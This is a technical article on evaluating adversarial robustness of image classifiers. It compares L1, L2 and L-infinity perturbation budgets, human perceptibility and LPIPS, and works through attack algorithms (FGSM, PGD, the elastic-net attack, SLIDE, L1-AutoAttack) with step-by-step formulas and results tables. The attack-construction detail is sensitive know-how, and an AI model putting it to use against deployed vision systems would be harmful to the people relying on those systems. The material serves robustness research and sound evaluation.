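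Human perception is a reason to reject very large budgets, but not to choose 8 levels for CIFAR-10 instead of 6 or 10. The exact values mostly follow precedent, and Scionis and colleagues call the use of a single budget arbitrary. Precedent is still useful because it lets readers compare results from different papers at the same budget, but it is a poor guide outside these datasets. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to justify their choice for each task. For yes-or-no features, they suggest limiting how many change. For malware, they observe that the size of the change may not matter as long as the program still does harm.

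### The grey-image limit

On the unit scale, every pixel value is within 0.5 of mid-grey. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.5 can therefore turn every image into the same uniform grey square. The classifier then receives the same input each time and can give only one label. With ten equally common classes, its robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. This budget equals 127.5 on the 8-bit scale and 2 for inputs standardised with σ = 0.25.

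The limit is lower for some images. If a photograph's values all lie between 0.2 and 0.8, a budget of 0.3 is enough to make it uniform.

Mądry and colleagues used the grey image to criticise a 2015 paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, which reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. The evaluation used only FGSM, which cannot turn an image grey because it moves each pixel by a fixed amount. At ε = 0.7, a pixel of 0.4 becomes 0 or 1 after clipping, and a white pixel either stays white or falls to 0.3. The evaluation therefore missed the grey image, which an attacker can make without knowing anything about the model.

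The same reasoning gives a limit for any norm. If two images with different correct labels are no more than 2ε apart, the image halfway between them is within ε of both. A classifier gives that halfway image one label, so it must be wrong for at least one of the two originals. Carlini and colleagues report that on MNIST the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so an L2 budget of 4.5 is enough to reach the halfway image for at least half of the digits. Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST model at this budget and reported quite good accuracy, but warned that the perturbations were large enough to confuse people.

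### When the true label becomes doubtful

Robust accuracy assumes that the original label is still correct after the attack. If the attack has made a 3 look like an 8, the metric still counts "3" as correct and "8" as an error, even though "8" now describes the image accurately.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes the second case, in which attacks change what people see while the model's prediction stays the same. The attacks altered MNIST digits either within an L-infinity limit or under the L0 norm, which counts how many values change. Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unmodified, to establish whether the label had changed. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports a similar, earlier study, which counted an attack as successful when the most common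 human answer differed from the original label. Training a model to keep the same prediction for every change within a large budget can therefore teach it to ignore changes that alter the correct label.

Doubts about the label also arise at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at this budget. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that the model had got wrong. The researchers accepted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. They judged 727 images invalid, about 7% of the 10,000 test images. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same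 wrong choice as the model, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of another class.

If the three people had classified all 7,371 remaining images correctly, they would have averaged 90.46% accuracy on the attacked test set. On this evidence, a perfect score at 8/255 is not a reasonable target. Removing the invalid images raised the model's score to 79.49%.

The study was small, and the raters worked on the project. The attack also did not cause every error, since the raters' average accuracy on the clean versions implies that they misread more than a tenth of those too. Still, their accuracy fell by at least 21% from clean to attacked images in every case, which is hard to explain if a perturbation of 8/255 always leaves the label clear.

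Whether an adversarial image fools people depends on the model under attack as well as on the budget. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Gaziv and others showing that adversarial images fool people more easily when the attacked network is robust. An attacker can fool an undefended network with changes that mean nothing to a person, but may have to make the image start to resemble another class to fool a robust one. A budget that was safely small for the models of 2017 may therefore become too large as defences improve. Some evaluations have used budgets that were too large from the start, a criticism that Croce and colleagues repeat about the DEEPSEC benchmark.

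### Rounding to 8-bit values

Attack software normally passes decimal pixel values directly to the model. An attacker who has to submit an ordinary image file cannot do this, because saving the file rounds each value to a whole level. The table shows how this rounding affects an FGSM change when the clean image also came from an 8-bit file.

| Budget in levels | Change after rounding | Effect |
|---|---|---|
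| 0.4 | 0 | the perturbation disappears |
| 1 | 1 | none |
| 1.4 | 1 | 29% smaller than the budget |
| 1.6 | 2 | 25% over the budget |
| 7.65 (ε = 0.03) | 8 | 5% over the budget |
| 8 | 8 | none |

Rounding to whole levels doesn't change an FGSM perturbation when the budget is a whole number of levels. PGD and other multi-step attacks can leave a pixel at any point within the budget, so rounding may shift it by up to half a level. That is a sixteenth of an eight-level budget, a quarter of a two-level budget and half of a one-level budget. With a one-level budget, each value can only rise by one level, fall by one level or stay the same, so rounding removes every change smaller than half a level and can double a change of exactly half a level.

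Rounding can remove some of an L2 attack's changes at standard budgets. The ImageNet L2 budget of 3.0, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, would change each value by about two levels. But an L2 step changes each value in proportion to its gradient, so many of the changes may be too small to survive rounding. An evaluation meant to represent uploaded files should round the attacked image, check that it is still within the budget, and then run the model on it.

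Rounding pixel values offers little defence by itself. In the GoogLeNet example from Goodfellow and colleagues, a perturbation of a single intensity level changed the network's classification, and an attacker could save a perturbation of that size to an image file without losing any of it to rounding.

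## L1, L2 and L-infinity distance between clean and perturbed inputs

A perturbation budget limits only one of the three distances, but an evaluator can measure the other two after the attack. For FGSM, these measurements add little because ε and the number of input values almost determine them. They are more useful for comparing attacks that distribute their changes differently.

### How the distances limit one another

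For a perturbation of n values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √n ‖δ‖₂ ≤ n ‖δ‖∞

For a perturbation with n entries, L-infinity ≤ L2 ≤ L1 ≤ √n · L2 ≤ n · L-infinity. The first inequality holds because the sum of squares inside L2 includes the square of the largest change. The second holds because squaring L1 gives the same sum of squares plus some products that cannot be negative. The third is a case of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the last holds because none of the n squares is larger than the square of the largest change. For the perturbation (0.03, −0.04, 0), the five quantities are 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.087 and 0.12.

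If only one value changes, all three distances are equal. If every value changes by the same amount, L1 and L2 take their largest possible values for that L-infinity distance. When only k values change, k can replace n in the formula.

Two perturbations with the same L1 distance can therefore look very different. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L1 distance of 12 could mean that 12 values each changed by 1, the full range from black to white. It could also mean that all 3,072 values changed by 0.0039, about one brightness level. The L2 distance is 3.46 in the first case and 0.22 in the second. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, measure this difference with what they call effective support:

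effective support = ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂²

This is 12 for the concentrated perturbation and 3,072 for the spread-out one. When the changes are unequal, it approximates the number of values that account for most of the perturbation.

The inequalities also show how far robustness under one norm carries over to another. A classifier that withstands every perturbation within one budget also withstands every perturbation in any smaller region inside that budget. The table shows the largest such regions for the CIFAR-10 reference budgets listed by Scionis and colleagues, ignoring the limits of the valid pixel range.

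| Withstands everything within | Guaranteed L1 | Guaranteed L2 | Guaranteed L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 of 12 | 12 | 0.22 | 0.0039 (1 level) |
| L2 of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0090 (2.3 levels) |
| L-infinity of 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 (8 levels) |

No row reaches the reference budget for another norm. For example, full robustness at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 guarantees robustness to L2 perturbations only up to a sixteenth of the usual L2 budget. The classifier may withstand much larger L2 perturbations in practice, but that requires separate testing.

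L2 and L-infinity budgets can differ greatly in strength even when they are written in the same units. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) treats an L2 budget of 64/255 and an L-infinity budget of 8/255 as comparable. It attributes the weaker effect of the L2 attack to the L2 limit spreading the change over all pixels. But an L2 limit does not force an attacker to spread the change, and this one would allow a single value to move by 64 levels. The attack is weaker mainly because the budget is small. The L2 budget allows 64 values to move by eight levels each, whereas the L-infinity budget lets every value in the image move that far. On a 224 by 224 colour image, a full FGSM step at 8/255 has an L2 distance of 12.2, nearly 50 times the L2 budget of 0.25. The paper does avoid the larger mistake of treating the small loss under the L2 attack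 as evidence of special robustness to L2 perturbations.

### FGSM's distances are almost fixed in advance

If no gradient entry is zero and no pixel needs clipping, FGSM changes each of the n input values by exactly ε. The L1 distance between the clean and perturbed inputs is then εn, and the L2 distance is ε√n.

| Dataset and budget | FGSM's L1 | Reference L1 budget | FGSM's L2 | Reference L2 budget |
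|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 96.4 | 12 | 1.74 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | 2,361 | 40 | 6.1 | 3.0 |

A standard FGSM perturbation therefore has an L1 distance 8 times the usual budget on CIFAR-10 and 59 times the usual budget on ImageNet. Its L2 distance is 3.5 times the usual budget on CIFAR-10 and twice the usual budget on ImageNet. To stay within the L1 budgets, FGSM could change each value by only about one brightness level on CIFAR-10 and by less than a tenth of a level on ImageNet.

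An attacker with an L1 budget of 96.4 could make large changes to a few well-chosen pixels. FGSM never does this, so an FGSM perturbation with an L1 distance of 96.4 does not represent such an attacker. FGSM's L1 distance depends mostly on ε and the image size. If it doubles between two experiments on the same dataset, ε has almost certainly doubled too. Any remaining difference comes from clipping and zero gradients, so it depends more on image brightness and the model's gradients than on how efficiently the attack uses its budget.

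### Sums and averages

The L1 distance is a sum over all values, but some authors divide it by n and report the mean absolute change. The L2 counterpart is the root-mean-square change, ‖δ‖₂ / √n. For an unclipped FGSM step both averages equal ε, so a mean absolute change of 0.031 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to an L1 distance of 96.4. A reader who compared 0.031 with the L1 budget of 12 would think the perturbation was tiny, when its L1 distance is about eight times the budget.

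Even careful papers can be ambiguous about whether L2 distance is averaged over pixels. Carlini and Wagner describe L2 as the "root-mean-square" distance, but they also say that turning one greyscale pixel from fully on to fully off gives an L2 change of 1.0, which is the distance without averaging. The root-mean-square change for one such pixel in an MNIST image would be 1/28, or about 0.036.

In colour images, changes can be averaged over pixels or over channel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels but 3,072 values, so summing the three channels and averaging over pixels gives three times the average per value. The L0 distance, which counts changes, also depends on this choice. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once however many of its channels change, while others count each channel separately.

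Budgets are easier to compare across image sizes as averages per value. The ImageNet L1 budget of 40 is more than three times the CIFAR-10 budget of 12, but spread evenly it allows a change of only 0.07 levels per value, against one level on CIFAR-10. The L2 budgets are much closer, at 2.0 levels per value on ImageNet and 2.3 on CIFAR-10.

### Nominal budget and applied size

The nominal budget is the number an evaluator gives the attack. The applied size is the distance between the clean image and the image the classifier receives. The applied size may be smaller because of clipping or zero gradients, or because the attack's formula produces a perturbation smaller than the budget.

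Shirian and colleagues compared L1 attacks with and without a cap on the change to each value. A capped perturbation might have looked less concentrated only because it was smaller, so for each successful capped attack, they recorded the L1 distance it reached and reran the uncapped attack on the same image with that distance as its budget. The two versions still distributed their changes differently, so size could not fully explain the difference.

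The size of the perturbation actually applied can also explain why one attack looks weaker than another at the same ε. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, provide enough measurements to check this. They trained 48 small, fully connected networks on 1,000 MNIST digits. Three were trained only on clean images and the other 45 on attacked images, with three random seeds for each combination of three attacks and five budgets.

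The three attacks, FGSM, the L2 step and the scaled gradient, each take a single step and then clip the pixels to between 0 and 1. The scaled gradient attack divides the gradient by its largest entry and multiplies the result by ε. Ismalej and colleagues call this attack "l∞-bounded" and Kurakin and colleagues called it "fast grad. L∞", but it is not the worst case within the L-infinity budget.

The table shows results for the middle of the five budgets. The distances are averages over 1,000 test images, measured after clipping. The last column is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the undefended networks, which classified 89.3% of the clean images correctly.

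| Attack | Nominal budget | Applied L1 | Applied L2 | Applied L-infinity | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8/255 | 14.27 | 0.67 | 0.031 | 23.2 |
| L2 step | 0.5 | 5.87 | 0.38 | 0.068 | 16.8 |
| Scaled gradient | 8/255 | 2.53 | 0.16 | 0.029 | 5.5 |

Without clipping or zero gradients, FGSM's L1 distance would have been 784 × 8/255, or 24.6. The actual distance was 14.27, which is 58% of that and the same as if about 455 of the 784 pixels had moved by the full ε. Clipping on the black background of the digits probably accounts for most of the difference.

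The share of pixels that changed hardly depended on the perturbation budget, ε. When ε rose sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255, FGSM's mean L1 distance rose fifteenfold, from 3.67 to 55.83. The L1 distance mostly follows ε, even on a dataset where clipping removes two-fifths of the perturbation.

The scaled-gradient attack used the same ε of 8/255 as FGSM, but it moved the inputs less than a fifth as far in L1 distance and a quarter as far in L2 distance, so it is unsurprising that it caused less damage.

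### The same attacks at equal L2 distance

The five budgets allow a comparison of FGSM with a scaled-gradient attack of almost the same applied L2 distance. Each pair of rows below shows FGSM at one ε and the scaled-gradient attack at four times that ε.

| Attack and ε | Applied L2 | Applied L1 | Applied L-infinity | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2/255 | 0.17 | 3.67 | 0.008 | 3.9 |
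| Scaled gradient, 8/255 | 0.16 | 2.53 | 0.029 | 5.5 |
| FGSM, 4/255 | 0.33 | 7.22 | 0.016 | 8.7 |
| Scaled gradient, 16/255 | 0.32 | 5.00 | 0.057 | 12.7 |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 0.67 | 14.27 | 0.031 | 23.2 |
| Scaled gradient, 32/255 | 0.64 | 9.89 | 0.114 | 38.0 |

In every pair, the scaled-gradient attack reduces the undefended networks' accuracy more than FGSM does, even though its L2 distance is slightly smaller and its L1 distance is much smaller. However, its largest change to any pixel is about 3.6 times FGSM's.

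The linear approximation predicts this, and neither attack is stronger in general. At equal ε, the difference in accuracy comes mostly from how much of the budget each formula uses.

The L2 step and the scaled-gradient attack point in exactly the same direction before clipping and differ only in length. If length is what matters, their results should lie on roughly one curve, and they do. In order of applied L2 distance, the two attacks alternate, starting with the scaled gradient:

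| Applied L2 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost | 5.5 | 6.6 | 12.7 | 16.8 | 38.0 | 46.4 |

The study therefore has two attack directions rather than three. The L2 and scaled-gradient attacks can also differ on individual images, because the L2 step keeps the perturbation's L2 length the same for every image before clipping, while the scaled-gradient attack keeps its largest change the same.

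The choice of attack also changes which defence looks best. Ismalej and colleagues first test each network against the attack it was trained on, and the networks trained with the scaled gradient lose the least accuracy. The results at the largest budget (ε = 32/255 or an L2 budget of 2.0) show why that comparison is unfair. The entries are again percentage points of accuracy lost.

| Trained with | Against its own attack | Against FGSM | Against the L2 step | Against the scaled gradient |
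|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 32.6 | 32.6 | 47.0 | 10.2 |
| L2 step | 39.8 | 41.2 | 39.8 | 13.9 |
| Scaled gradient | 17.3 | 72.1 | 66.6 | 17.3 |

The networks trained with the scaled gradient rank first only when each defence faces a different attack. When all the defences face the same attack, these networks rank last, even under the attack they trained on. Their remaining accuracy under the scaled gradient is 74.1%, slightly below the 75.6% and 75.8% of the other two defences. Under FGSM it is only 19.2%, compared with 53.3% for the FGSM-trained networks. A likely reason is that the networks trained with the scaled gradient saw much smaller perturbations in training.

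Ismalej and colleagues recognise that tests with equal values of ε are not equally difficult. They therefore measure how far an attack moves an image within the network's internal representation, the list of activations in its second-to-last layer. At the three largest budgets, images moved furthest on average in the networks trained with the scaled gradient, and they conclude that accuracy and representational stability can rank defences in opposite ways. The accuracy results do not really support that conclusion, because these networks also have the lowest accuracy at those budgets under any single attack. The rankings disagree because each defence was tested with a different attack, and using the same attack for all of them removes most of the disagreement.

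The study used small networks trained on a sixtieth of the MNIST training set, and a multi-step attack would probably lower all the accuracies. The paper does not state which network's attacks produced the measured distances, so pairing those distances with the accuracy of the undefended networks is approximate. The L2 match also uses averages over images rather than matching each image. Ismalej and colleagues suggest extending their work by matching budgets on the size of the perturbation actually applied. Such a test would show whether the reversal holds on larger networks.

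### Whether the distances track what people see

Matching attacks on distance requires choosing a distance measure. For images, the usual justification for the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms is that people will not notice a change that is small by these measures. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity, and left finding a better one to future work. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 used these norms. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed a good match with perception without giving evidence.

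Sen and colleagues then tested the match on people. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and increased a perturbation step by step until the picture looked just noticeably different. The test covered ten kinds of perturbation, including FGSM and PGD noise. Of the 68 participants, 42 passed all the attention checks. If people judged differences by some norm, every kind of perturbation would become noticeable at the same distance in that norm. The table gives three comparisons, with median distances on the 8-bit scale.

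| Distance | Picture | Perturbation | Just noticeable at |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | panda | FGSM noise | 1,068,581 |
| L1 | panda | 96 scattered pixels | 8,928 |
| L2 | macaw | PGD noise | 1,049 |
| L2 | macaw | every value moved equally towards mid-grey | 4,402 |
| L-infinity | cat | 8 × 12 rectangle | 35 |
| L-infinity | cat | 101 × 101 rectangle | 12 |

The L1 thresholds differ by a factor of 120, so L1 distance is a very poor guide to visibility when one perturbation is dense and the other sparse. The L2 thresholds differ by a factor of about four, and the L-infinity thresholds by a factor of about three.

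No other norm can solve the problem, because all of these norms ignore where a change occurs. People noticed a change to 288 red values in the cat picture at a median of 37 levels when the values were around the eyes and 62 when they were scattered at random. The two perturbations have identical norms at any given level. The best approximation was the 3-norm, which is the cube root of the sum of the cubed absolute changes, but it still varied considerably.

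Each picture had 268,203 values, so the panda's L1 distance of 1,068,581 is an average change of about four levels per value. The median participant could therefore just see FGSM noise at roughly the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255. However, participants could look back at the original picture, which people checking images in practice usually cannot do, and the experiment used only three photographs. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, report that people almost always missed the smallest perturbations in their study but detected larger ones fairly consistently.

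Visibility also varies between attacks with the same L-infinity budget. In a user study in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people saw 40 images from four attacks, all with ε = 16, and had to choose the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Since every image was perturbed and everyone had to choose half, these figures measure relative visibility, not how often people would spot an attack unprompted.

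A large distance does not always mean a visible change either. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation or shift, which people barely notice. If a white bar 20 pixels high and a few pixels wide moves one pixel to the right on a black background, 40 pixels change by the full range. The L1 distance is 40, the L2 distance is about 6.3 and the L-infinity distance is 1, yet the picture still shows the same bar. That L-infinity distance is more than three times the usual budget for MNIST.

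### Perceptual measures such as LPIPS

Researchers also use measures designed for comparing images. The oldest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the largest possible signal with the average squared change. It depends only on the L2 distance and the number of values, so for unclipped FGSM it is determined by ε. When ε is 8/255, PSNR is 30.1 decibels for images of any size. The structural similarity index (SSIM) is more informative because it compares brightness, contrast and structure in small regions. It equals 1 when the images are identical.

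Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares two images by the internal activations they produce in a neural network. As *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) explains, the calculation normalises the activations at each position in the image and then compares them, using weights learned from human judgements. A lower value means the images are more similar.

LPIPS can distinguish between perturbations with the same L-infinity budget, and it can compare an attack with an ordinary image operation. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports a mean LPIPS of 0.067 for its attack at 8/255. Saving the same images as near-lossless JPEG files gave 0.006, and cropping two pixels and resizing gave 0.074. By this measure, the attack changed the images about as much as a tiny crop, although the paper reports that some perturbations were visible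 on close inspection.

LPIPS rises quickly with the budget. In *RAID* (2025), a dataset of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, mean LPIPS rose from 0.09 at 8/255 to 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255, while SSIM fell from 0.85 to 0.63 and 0.47. *RAID* warns that a low LPIPS value supports the claim that measured distortion is low, but not that the perturbation is invisible. Shirian and colleagues apply the same caution to their results from LPIPS and DISTS, another learned image distance.

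The experiment by Sen and colleagues justifies that caution. Neither SSIM nor the distance between a deep network's activations gave a constant threshold at which people noticed a change. The network distance performed particularly badly on adversarial noise. For the macaw image, the just-noticeable distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for PGD noise. The network distance used the final hidden layer of an ordinary classifier, without weights learned from human judgements, so this was not a test of LPIPS itself.

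*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* uses LPIPS as a budget, but this has a further weakness, because LPIPS relies on a neural network and an attacker can fool it too. *E-LPIPS* (2019) shows both visibly different images with a small LPIPS distance and nearly identical images with a large one. *R-LPIPS* (2023) finds perturbations with an L-infinity distance of at most 0.05 that produce a large LPIPS distance. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible perturbations often reverse which of two images a metric ranks as closer to a reference, while people's opinion stays the same.

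The first kind of failure described in *E-LPIPS* is more serious for a robustness test, because an attack with an LPIPS budget can make changes that people see easily but that barely change the LPIPS distance. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) notes that researchers sometimes ask people to tell original images from attacked ones, since computed measures do not always agree with human vision.

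## L1 distance as a budget for attacks

An evaluator can use L1 distance to report the size of perturbations from an attack designed for another norm, or to set a budget within which an attack searches for the most damaging perturbation. Only the L1 budget measures robustness to L1 perturbations, because an attack designed for another norm does not search the other perturbations with the same L1 distance.

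*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) tested a CIFAR-10 network that other researchers had trained to resist L-infinity attacks. The network classified 88.7% of clean images correctly, but only 4.9% under L1 attacks with a budget of 12. An FGSM perturbation with an L1 distance of 12 would move each value by about one brightness level, and a network trained for L-infinity robustness should withstand most such changes. An evaluator who ran only FGSM could therefore conclude that this network is robust at an L1 distance of 12.

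A reported distance is more informative when the attack succeeds than when it fails. If FGSM changes an image's label at an L1 distance of 96, the classifier is not robust on that image at an L1 budget of 96. The smallest L1 distance that changes the label may be far lower.

### The elastic-net attack

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, introduced the elastic-net attack, which searches for a small perturbation that makes the classifier output a chosen wrong label t. It minimises

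c · f(x′, t) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

while keeping every value of x′ between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how much the L1 distance counts, and c sets how much the misclassification counts. The function f measures how far the classifier is from outputting t:

f(x′, t) = max(highest score of any other class − score of t, −κ)

The function f is positive while some other class has a higher score than t. Once t leads by κ, f stops falling, so the attack gains nothing from a larger lead. A higher κ therefore requires a more confident misclassification.

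In each iteration, the attack takes an ordinary gradient step on c · f + ‖δ‖₂², then compares each value with the original image. If the two differ by β or less, it restores the original value. Otherwise, it moves the value back towards the original by β and clips it to the valid range. With β = 0.01, changes of (0.05, −0.03, 0.008) become (0.04, −0.02, 0). At the end, the attack returns the image with the smallest L1 distance, or the smallest combined L1 and L2 penalty, from all the iterations that produced the label t.

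The L1 penalty can remove small changes completely because its slope is the same for a tiny change as for a large one. The L2 penalty leaves many tiny changes in place because its slope shrinks towards zero as the change does. If β is 0, the objective is the same as in Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. They kept pixels in range with a change of variables, but Chen and colleagues found that this method made the results insensitive to β, so they replaced it with the shrinking step.

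The elastic-net attack has no fixed budget. To compare it with attacks that have one, an evaluator counts an image as broken at a budget of 12 if the attack finds a perturbation with an L1 distance of at most 12 that makes the model misclassify it.

An attack can have an L1 limit and still be a poor L1 attack. An example is the "L1" fast gradient method that Chen and colleagues use as a baseline in *EAD*, which divides the gradient by its L1 norm and multiplies the result by ε. For a gradient of (3, −1, 0.5, −0.5) and a budget of 0.4, the perturbation is (0.24, −0.08, 0.04, −0.04), with a predicted gain of 0.84. Using the whole 0.4 on the first value gives 1.20.

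### SLIDE

PGD alternates between a gradient step and a projection, which moves the perturbation to the nearest point within the budget. With an L1 budget, the best linear step changes only one value. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found PGD inefficient in this case and proposed Sparse L1 Descent (SLIDE), which changes a chosen share of the values in every step:

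1. Compute the gradient at the current attacked image.
2. Select the values with the largest absolute gradients, for example the top 1%.
3. Move each selected value by the same amount in the direction of its gradient's sign, so that the absolute changes add up to the step size.
4. If the perturbation now exceeds the L1 budget, project it back.

The projection subtracts the same amount λ from the absolute size of every change, stopping at zero, with λ chosen so that the remaining sizes add up to ε.

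On CIFAR-10, the top 1% is 31 of the 3,072 values. Shirian and colleagues give SLIDE's released step size as 0.255 times the budget. With a budget of 12, a step therefore moves each of the 31 values by about 0.1, or 25 brightness levels.

Croce and Hein found that a share of 1% worked best on average for CIFAR-10, but that the best share varied between classifiers. A fixed share can therefore make one defence look stronger than another only because that share is less suited to attacking it.

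### Why the one-value step wastes budget

The usual L1 budget for CIFAR-10 is 12, but a pixel value between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 1. The one-value step applies the whole budget to the value with the steepest gradient, so clipping discards at least 11 of the 12. If that value starts at 0.8 and its gradient is positive, the attack changes it by only 0.2.

Croce and Hein worked out the best linear step when the perturbation must satisfy both the L1 budget and the pixel limits. The attacker ranks the values by the absolute size of their gradients and moves the top-ranked value as far as the pixel limits allow. The attacker then repeats this down the ranking until the budget runs out. The last value moved gets whatever budget is left.

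Suppose the gradient is again (3, −1, 0.5, −0.5), the image is (0.7, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5) and the budget is 1. The one-value step would raise the first value by 1, but clipping limits the increase to 0.3, for a gain of 0.9. The corrected step raises the first value by 0.3, lowers the second by 0.4 and raises the third by the remaining 0.3. Its gain is 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.15 = 1.45.

The number of values in this step depends on how much room each pixel has to change. If pixel values were uniformly random, the average room would be 0.5, so a budget of 12 would cover about 24 values (the exact expectation is 24.67). Real photographs are not uniformly random, but the calculation helps explain why SLIDE works better with 31 values per step than with one.

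### Projecting onto the budget and the pixel range together

Earlier L1 versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), including SLIDE, projected the perturbation onto the L1 budget and then clipped the image to the valid pixel range. This order can leave part of the budget unused, because clipping shrinks the perturbation after the projection. Suppose pixel values range from 0 to 1, two pixels start at 0.9 and 0.4, a gradient step proposes raising them by 0.6 and 0.5, and the budget is 0.5. Projection reduces the increases to 0.3 and 0.2. Clipping then cuts the first increase to 0.1, since that pixel cannot exceed 1, so the attack uses only 0.3 of its budget.

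| Method | Amount subtracted (λ) | Final changes | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project onto the L1 budget, then clip | 0.3 | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.3 |
| Project onto both limits together | 0.1 | (0.1, 0.4) | 0.5 |

The first method subtracts too much because it counts a change to the first pixel that clipping later removes. The second method finds the λ for which the changes add up to the budget after the pixel limits apply:

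Σ max(0, min(|uᵢ − xᵢ| − λ, roomᵢ)) = ε

Here uᵢ is the value that the gradient step produces, and roomᵢ is how far pixel i can move in that direction. If the clipped changes fit within the budget, λ is zero. The calculation takes about the same time as an ordinary L1 projection, since both require sorting the values.

Croce and Hein proved that projecting and then clipping never gives a larger L1 distance than the exact projection, and that it gives a strictly smaller one under fairly weak conditions. The attack then cannot reach some allowed perturbations. In their simulations, the shortfall was largest for steps that changed fewer than about 50 values, a range that includes SLIDE's default on CIFAR-10. Replacing SLIDE's projection with the exact one improved the attack slightly.

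### The L1 version of AutoAttack

AutoAttack's gradient attack is Auto-PGD (APGD), a form of PGD that sets its own step size. The L1 version also sets how many values to change. It begins with a fifth of them, about 614 on CIFAR-10. After every 4% of its iterations, it counts the values changed by the best perturbation so far and divides by 1.5 to get the number to change in the next steps, so the changes become concentrated on fewer values as the search proceeds.

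The step size starts at ε. If the number of values has not fallen by more than 5% since the last check, the attack divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. Otherwise, it resets the step size to ε and restarts from the best perturbation found.

The full version also starts with budgets larger than ε, which help the search find a good starting point. It spends 30% of its iterations at 3ε, 30% at 2ε and the last 40% at ε, projecting the perturbation onto the smaller budget each time the budget shrinks. This is legitimate because only perturbations within ε count in the end.

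L1-AutoAttack combines APGD under two loss functions with FAB, a minimum-norm attack, and Square Attack, which makes random changes without using gradients. The table gives robust accuracy at an L1 budget of 12 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. SLIDE and APGD had 100 iterations each, while the elastic-net attack had nine times as many so it could search for c. L1-AutoAttack had a larger computing budget.

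| Network | Clean | Elastic-net | SLIDE | L1-APGD | L1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against L1-APGD | 87.1 | 64.6 | 66.6 | 61.3 | 60.3 |
| Trained against all three norms | 82.1 | 51.6 | 53.2 | 49.7 | 46.5 |
| Trained against L2 attacks | 91.5 | 40.3 | 35.1 | 30.2 | 26.9 |
| Trained against L-infinity attacks | 88.7 | 14.5 | 14.2 | 8.0 | 4.9 |
| Known to mask its gradients | 79.4 | 44.9 | 33.3 | 41.4 | 16.9 |

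APGD finds more errors than the other two single attacks on every network except the last, whose gradients are misleading. Square Attack alone cuts that network's accuracy to 20.2%. The original paper reported 53.0% accuracy for the network trained against all three norms, so the weaker attacks had overstated its L1 robustness by 6.5 points. Another defence's accuracy fell from a reported 59.63% to 7.6%.

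L1-AutoAttack also misses some errors. On the network trained against L1-APGD, a combination of five older attacks gave a robust accuracy of 59.7%, slightly below AutoAttack's 60.3%. Croce and Hein think the network had slightly overfitted to the attack it trained on.

Adversarial training against L1 attacks had been difficult. Earlier researchers who used L1 PGD got a model with less than 8% robust accuracy at a budget of 12. Croce and Hein suspect that PGD's perturbations all changed a similar number of values, so the model was not trained on the rest of the allowed set, but they do not fully test this hypothesis.

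### The 2017 attack on an L-infinity defence

Mądry's group released its adversarially trained MNIST network in 2017 with a public challenge to attack it. The challenge allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-Based Adversarial Examples*, dropped that limit and used the elastic-net attack. They built perturbations that fooled three undefended networks with the same architecture, then tested whether these also fooled the defended one.

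The table shows the untargeted results on 1,000 test digits. The distances are averages over successful attacks, and κ is the confidence setting.

| Attack | Setting | Success rate | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | ε = 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.27 | 0.80 |
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | κ = 50 | 99.1% | 78.7 | 5.60 | 0.94 |
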